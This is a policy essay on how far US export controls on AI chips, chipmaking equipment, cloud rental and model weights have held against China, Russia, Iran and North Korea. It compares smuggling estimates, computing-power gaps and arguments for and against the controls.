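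Buyers on Taobao paid a fraction of Anthropic's official price for access to Claude, whereas smuggled AI chips sell at a premium. The discount is possible partly because several people can share one subscription. It may also reflect the risks to the buyer, since the reseller may be able to read every question and the buyer cannot easily tell whether Claude or a cheaper model wrote the answer. Buyers could lawfully use Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so their purchases suggest that a gap remains between Chinese and American models.

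Providers' disclosures show that restricted users gain access, but not how many. In August 2025 Anthropic reported a selected case in which North Korean workers had used Claude to win and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies. OpenAI says that since the summer of 2026 it has closed groups of linked accounts, thousands of them in some weeks and tens of thousands in others. A high number of bans could reflect good enforcement or common evasion, and outsiders cannot tell which without knowing how many such accounts remain open.

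A user can evade a ban by opening a new account, which costs little, whereas a smuggler who loses a server loses a quarter of a million dollars. But the provider can end the service at once, as with rented chips, leaving the user with old answers but no model. The provider can also see what customers ask for. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents bans as one of several layers of defense, alongside training and automatic filters. OpenAI has also asked Congress for tighter export controls.

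### Why a stolen model still needs chips

A file of weights does nothing until somebody loads it into the memory of suitable chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8 bits per parameter would need

*2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 H100s*

just to hold the weights, or five servers with eight chips each. More compact storage could roughly halve that. At the prices paid for the servers that went to Russia, five would cost about $1.4 million, and smugglers have moved far more than that in a single shipment. Controls on chips therefore cannot stop a restricted state from running one copy of a leading model.

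Chip controls can limit how much work a model does. On one day in early 2025, about 1,800 H800s served all of DeepSeek's users and produced 168 billion tokens of answers, or about 93 million per chip. At that rate, one chip could support about 18 software agents that write code or probe foreign networks all day, if each produces 5 million tokens a day. The 760 H100s that a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence could support about 14,000 agents, and 100,000 agents would need about 5,400 chips. These figures are rough because agents also read a great deal, and each chip would probably support fewer agents running a larger model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

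Chinese developers are already short of computing power, although they have the weights of their own models and all the published ones. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that this shortage was holding back Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, and blamed both export controls and a lack of money. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A stolen model would not relieve the shortage, and its new owner would need still more chips to train a successor.

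## Which controls held, and whether leaky controls are worth having

The ban on selling EUV machines to China is the clearest example of a control that held, since none has ever gone there. Most of the other controls let goods through, but buyers still got fewer than they wanted, got older ones, or paid more. The table gives an estimated leak share where one exists and the best substitute measure where none does.

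| Item and buyer | Leak share or best proxy | Delay | Price premium | Largest scale reached | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, Soviet bloc | Small, most were home-made copies | 7–8 years | Bearable | About 15,000 mainframes in all | Supercomputers |
| Chipmaking equipment, Soviet Union | Over 2,500 major pieces, some legal | Unknown | Bearable | Perhaps 60,000–600,000 microprocessors a year | Cheap mass production |
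| Phones, North Korea | Nearly 100% | 6 months | Small on one model | Millions of phones | 4G until 2023 |
| Network parts, Iran | $32 million from ZTE | Unknown | Unknown | National networks | Little, as far as is known |
| AI chips, Iran | Some H200s | About 18 months | Unknown | 30 H100e in one machine | Large clusters |
| Software and media, Cuba | One copy is enough | Days | None | Perhaps 6 million people | Online services |
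| Ordinary chips, Russia | Imports near or above pre-war value | Months of disruption in 2022 | Mostly under 50% | Parts for about 115 missiles a month | New Baikal and Elbrus processors |
| AI servers, Russia | About 8,000 H100s | About 18 months | None visible in export records | No known large cluster | A 100,000-chip cluster |
| AI chips, China | 19–57% | Months | 28% to about 100% | 4,800 chips in one documented deal | Clusters like the largest American ones |
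| TSMC dies, Huawei | 2–3 million dies | Unknown | Unknown | Up to about 1 million AI chips | A steady supply after 2024 |
| EUV machines, China | None | None delivered yet | – | None | The machine itself |
| Rented AI chips, Chinese companies | Mostly legal until November 2026 | Months | Unknown | 83,000 H100e in one reported plan | Possession of the chips |
| Closed model weights | No confirmed theft by a state | 3–10 months for an equal open model | Open models are free | Unlimited copies | The newest closed models |

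The leak share is a poor guide to whether a control worked. It is close to 100 percent for both North Korea's phones and Russia's H100s, because neither country makes its own or can buy them legally. The phone ban achieved almost nothing, but the known deliveries of H100s left Russia far short of a leading AI cluster.

### What durable chokepoints have in common

Having few suppliers does not ensure that a control holds. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and the control on them held. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, yet it made millions of dies for Huawei, which the research firm SemiAnalysis blames on weak checks on its end customers. The difference seems to be the number of buyers. ASML sells its EUV machines to a handful of companies it knows well, so a front company would be noticed, but one can go unnoticed among the hundreds of firms that send designs to TSMC.

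Size matters even less when nobody keeps count of the items. An EUV machine would be hard to lose track of, but thousands of bulky AI servers have disappeared, allegedly while inspectors looked at replicas. Iran controlled phones quite well through its register, even though they fit in a pocket.

The ZTE denial order is the best evidence that dependence on the maker matters, since the company stopped its main operations within four weeks of losing its American suppliers. A chip in a Russian missile needs no updates or spare parts and has to work only once, so cutting off the maker's support would have little effect on it. AI chips fall somewhere between these cases because clusters need repairs, but Chinese buyers apparently manage without Nvidia's help, since they keep paying a premium for smuggled chips.

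A buyer who needs thousands of units at once should be easier to stop. Soviet traders could smuggle a few VAX computers for chip designers, but they could never have supplied 50,000 enterprises. But if the prosecutors in the Supermicro case are right, servers with about 16,000 AI chips reached China through one front company in two months.

An agreement among governments works only if it includes the governments whose companies make the goods, and if those governments are willing to stop the exports. The United Nations ban on electronics for North Korea binds every member state but is among the weakest controls in the table, because China lets the phones through. The smaller group that acted against Russia in 2022 included Taiwan, and TSMC stopped supplying Russian processor designers within days. Sometimes one government has enough leverage by itself. India never joined the controls on Russia,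 but its electronics exports to Russia collapsed after the US Treasury warned Indian banks.

Rapid technological progress hurts copyists much more than smugglers. Each generation of the Soviet bloc's IBM copies arrived seven or eight years after the original, but smugglers got the B200 to China within months because they didn't have to learn how to make it. Smugglers do have to keep shipping newer chips, though. A country with plenty of H100s in 2024 soon wanted Blackwells, while a machine tool bought in 1981 could cut propellers for decades.

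EUV machines have all six features, so that case alone can't show which ones matter. Comparing it with the leaks suggests that a short list of well-known customers and lasting dependence on the maker matter most. This is a judgement based on about a dozen cases, not a statistical result.

### The leaks nobody sees

Much of the evidence about smuggling comes from indictments and journalists' investigations, so it mostly covers smugglers who were careless or unlucky. Epoch AI points out that detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting its shipments, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deliveries. Recent smuggling will therefore usually look smaller than it is.

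Sellers may not see diversion either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* that Blackwell chips turned up in late November 2026 in a Shanghai data centre linked to a former executive of Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Days later, Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

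Customs records provide further evidence, because the importing and exporting countries each keep their own. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses similar mismatches to value the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. According to the paper, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be over a million H100s, compared with Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents up to the end of 2025.

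Part of the mismatch is innocent, because China records where a server was made, whereas Taiwan records where it sent the server. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. Nanos and colleagues infer that many were AI servers from the average price of those from Malaysia and Indonesia, which was $350,000 to $450,000 each. The inference is reasonable, though their firm sells the more detailed data behind it.

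Finding no leak is good evidence that controls on EUV machines have held, because ASML would notice if a machine went missing, but it is much weaker evidence for model weights, which a spy can copy without removing anything.

Lags are also hard to interpret, since a country may be behind for reasons unrelated to controls, such as central planning in the Soviet Union or a small budget in Iran. The best evidence comes from comparing the same buyer before and after a control. The collapse of Huawei's phone business, for example, had several causes, but losing TSMC as a supplier must explain a good part of it.

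### How much computing power China is missing

People who defend the AI chip controls acknowledge that the controls leak. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote in a 2025 CNAS report that smuggling probably "significantly undermines" them, and took this as a reason to improve enforcement. They estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024. Even at 40 percent, most of that computing power came from other sources, and smugglers had not made up for the legal sales the controls prevented.

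Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. By Epoch's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 14 million H100e, or 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. So even with the smuggled chips counted, those five companies had more than seven times as much computing power as all of China. Without them, the companies would have had nearly twelve times as much.

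Chinese companies can also rent chips through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent. Chinese customers could have been using at most that many, and the real figure must be far lower because they were competing with everyone else for the same chips.

Chinese companies also invest less, so these totals don't show how much of the gap the controls caused. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, gets closer by comparing two American policies. Under the "transactional" policy, Chinese companies could rent chips from the big American cloud providers. Under the strict policy, Washington would enforce its limits on renting and smuggling and stop licensing H200s for China. The table shows how many times more computing power the United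 States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use, counting any chips they rent.

| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

The strict policy leaves a wider gap in both columns. Critics would object that the choice of policy affects which column applies, because strict controls give China more reason to build its own chips. Even if they are completely right, and production grows quickly under strict controls and slowly under the transactional policy, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy on these figures. Under strict controls, however, China would enter the 2030s with a much stronger chip industry, and American companies would have given up years of sales.

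The strict policy has its effect early. Rhodium Group expects it to double the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12. The value of that wider gap depends on what AI can do by then. Some people expect AI to start building its own successors within a few years (recursive self-improvement) and to give whoever gets there first a decisive lead. They would accept a stronger Huawei in 2032 in exchange for a wide gap in 2027. People who expect gradual progress have more reason to care about 2032.

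### Efficiency, substitution and lost sales

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) makes the best-known argument that hardware controls are futile. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20s, which were legal at the time. The model matched or beat leading open models on several tests. Tencent saved computing power by activating only part of the model for each word, using 16-bit numbers and splitting the work so that the chips spent less time waiting for each other.

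The three researchers also examined Tencent's published code for signs of the hardware. The code used communication software that works only on Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation, and a direct link between chips that Nvidia allows only on data centre models. Those clues can't distinguish an H20 from a banned H100, so the evidence that Tencent used H20s is its own statement. Tencent had openly named A100s and H100s in other projects, which makes that statement more believable.

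Hunyuan-Large was a fairly small project, however. It has 52 billion active parameters and trained on about 7 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that took

*6 × 52 × 10⁹ × 7 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations*

Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance, but in the 16-bit arithmetic that Tencent used, it is about 15 percent as fast. The H20s needed would have cost nearly three times as much as H100s for the same work, assuming that the chips ran at 40 percent of top speed for 90 days and that an H20 costs $12,000 and an H100 $30,000.

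| Training run | H100s needed | H20s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large | 700, for $21 million | 4,700, for $57 million |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,500, for $1 billion | 217,000, for $2.6 billion |

Tencent could easily afford an extra $36 million, but an extra $1.6 billion is a serious cost even for a large company, which would also have to make more than 200,000 chips work together. The example shows that the controls of 2024 didn't stop China from training good models but did make larger ones more expensive.

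Another weakness of the efficiency argument is that scarcity did not give Chinese engineers a method that their rivals lacked. The 16-bit format that Tencent used came from Google, which introduced it in 2019, and Microsoft wrote the software that split up the work. American developers use the same methods on far more chips, though scarcity may have made Chinese engineers adopt them sooner.

The paper's argument about thresholds is stronger. When Washington restricted the RTX 4090, a gaming card that can also run AI models, Nvidia made a slightly slower 4090D for China. Gupta and colleagues expect every new limit to produce another chip just below it. They suggest that the government identify the most harmful uses of AI, devise tests for them, and train models on restricted hardware to see what China could achieve. Washington would then know how far behind China was, but the testing would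 not keep China behind.

Nvidia's objections are mainly about markets. In May 2025, Huang said that "Export control was a failure" (Dyos, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, 2025). He valued China's AI market at $50 billion and said it was effectively closed to American industry (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). In December 2026, he told House committees that the controls gave Huawei a protected market to grow in, and that America risked losing AI infrastructure to China as it had lost 5G.

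Beijing, as well as Washington, restricts Nvidia's sales in China. H200s sold to China under American licences brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Nvidia said that Chinese restrictions kept it from selling all the H200s its licences covered. If Washington dropped its controls, Nvidia would probably recover only part of the $50 billion.

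The comparison with 5G also looks premature. Huawei could sell 5G equipment around the world because it could make enough of it, but it can't yet make enough AI chips even for China. Huang's warning may prove right in the 2030s.

Nvidia and its allies also hope that selling chips will keep China dependent on American technology. But dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington is prepared to cut off the supply, which would be an export control. The threat worked against ZTE within weeks, and President Trump then withdrew it.

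Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". His company competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

### A wide gap in chips and a narrow one in models

China's best open AI model was about three months behind in early December 2026 by one count, even though the country has so much less computing power that its models might be expected to trail by years. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, and a percentage difference on a test is a poor measure of the lag in time, since a few points near the top of a scale can represent months of work. But Western estimates also put the lag at months rather than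 years.

This may be because following takes fewer resources than leading, though critics of the controls take it as proof of failure. A developer a few months behind can read published research, avoid other people's dead ends and train on a stronger model's answers. Test scores also measure the quality of a single answer, not how many answers a company can afford to give.

The narrow gap may not last. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* says American companies and the US government are cutting off methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. These forecasts date from the month BIS restricted renting, when alarm was at its height. Even if the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to say why, because chips and American models became harder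 to access at about the same time.

### Enough for one purpose but not for another

A control holds for a particular purpose as long as the buyer can't get enough of the goods for that purpose from all sources combined. The amount needed differs enormously from one purpose to another.

| Purpose | Rough requirement | Has a restricted state managed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a missile | At most about a thousand ordinary chips | Russia has |
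| Reading licence plates | Ordinary processors | North Korea has |
| Running one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35 H100s | Russia received enough for over 200 copies |
| Running a million software agents all day | About 54,000 H100s | China has enough chips, Russia has no known supply that large |
| One training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 32,500 H100s working together | China could on paper, at Horinger or on rented chips |
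| All the work of xAI at the end of 2025 | About 660,000 H100e | No Chinese company is known to have had as much |

Much of the disagreement about the controls comes from judging them by different outcomes. People worried about Russian missiles or North Korean surveillance see complete failure, while those worried about who builds the most capable AI see a country that could manage one very large training run but not many at once.

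Leading AI companies need many times the computing power of any single training run, because they also run experiments, repeat failed attempts, produce training data and serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, which would be at most about twice China's total.

Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by then is roughly what xAI had. A single Chinese developer with all of those chips could have competed with a leading American company. But many of them seem to have gone to different buyers, a few hundred or a few thousand at a time. A leaky control can therefore still do some good by dividing the smuggled chips among many buyers.

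Chinese commentators make a similar distinction. Analysts cited in the state-run Global Times expect tighter controls to make the most advanced models harder to train, but still see room for affordable AI services on Chinese chips (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

A restricted state can also decide who gets the chips it has. The Soviet armed forces had first pick of the good chips, and a Chinese or Russian army that needs a few thousand H100s could take them from companies. Limits on quantity therefore affect the military last, which weakens the military justification for them. They have much more effect on how many experiments a developer can run and how many people can use the resulting models.
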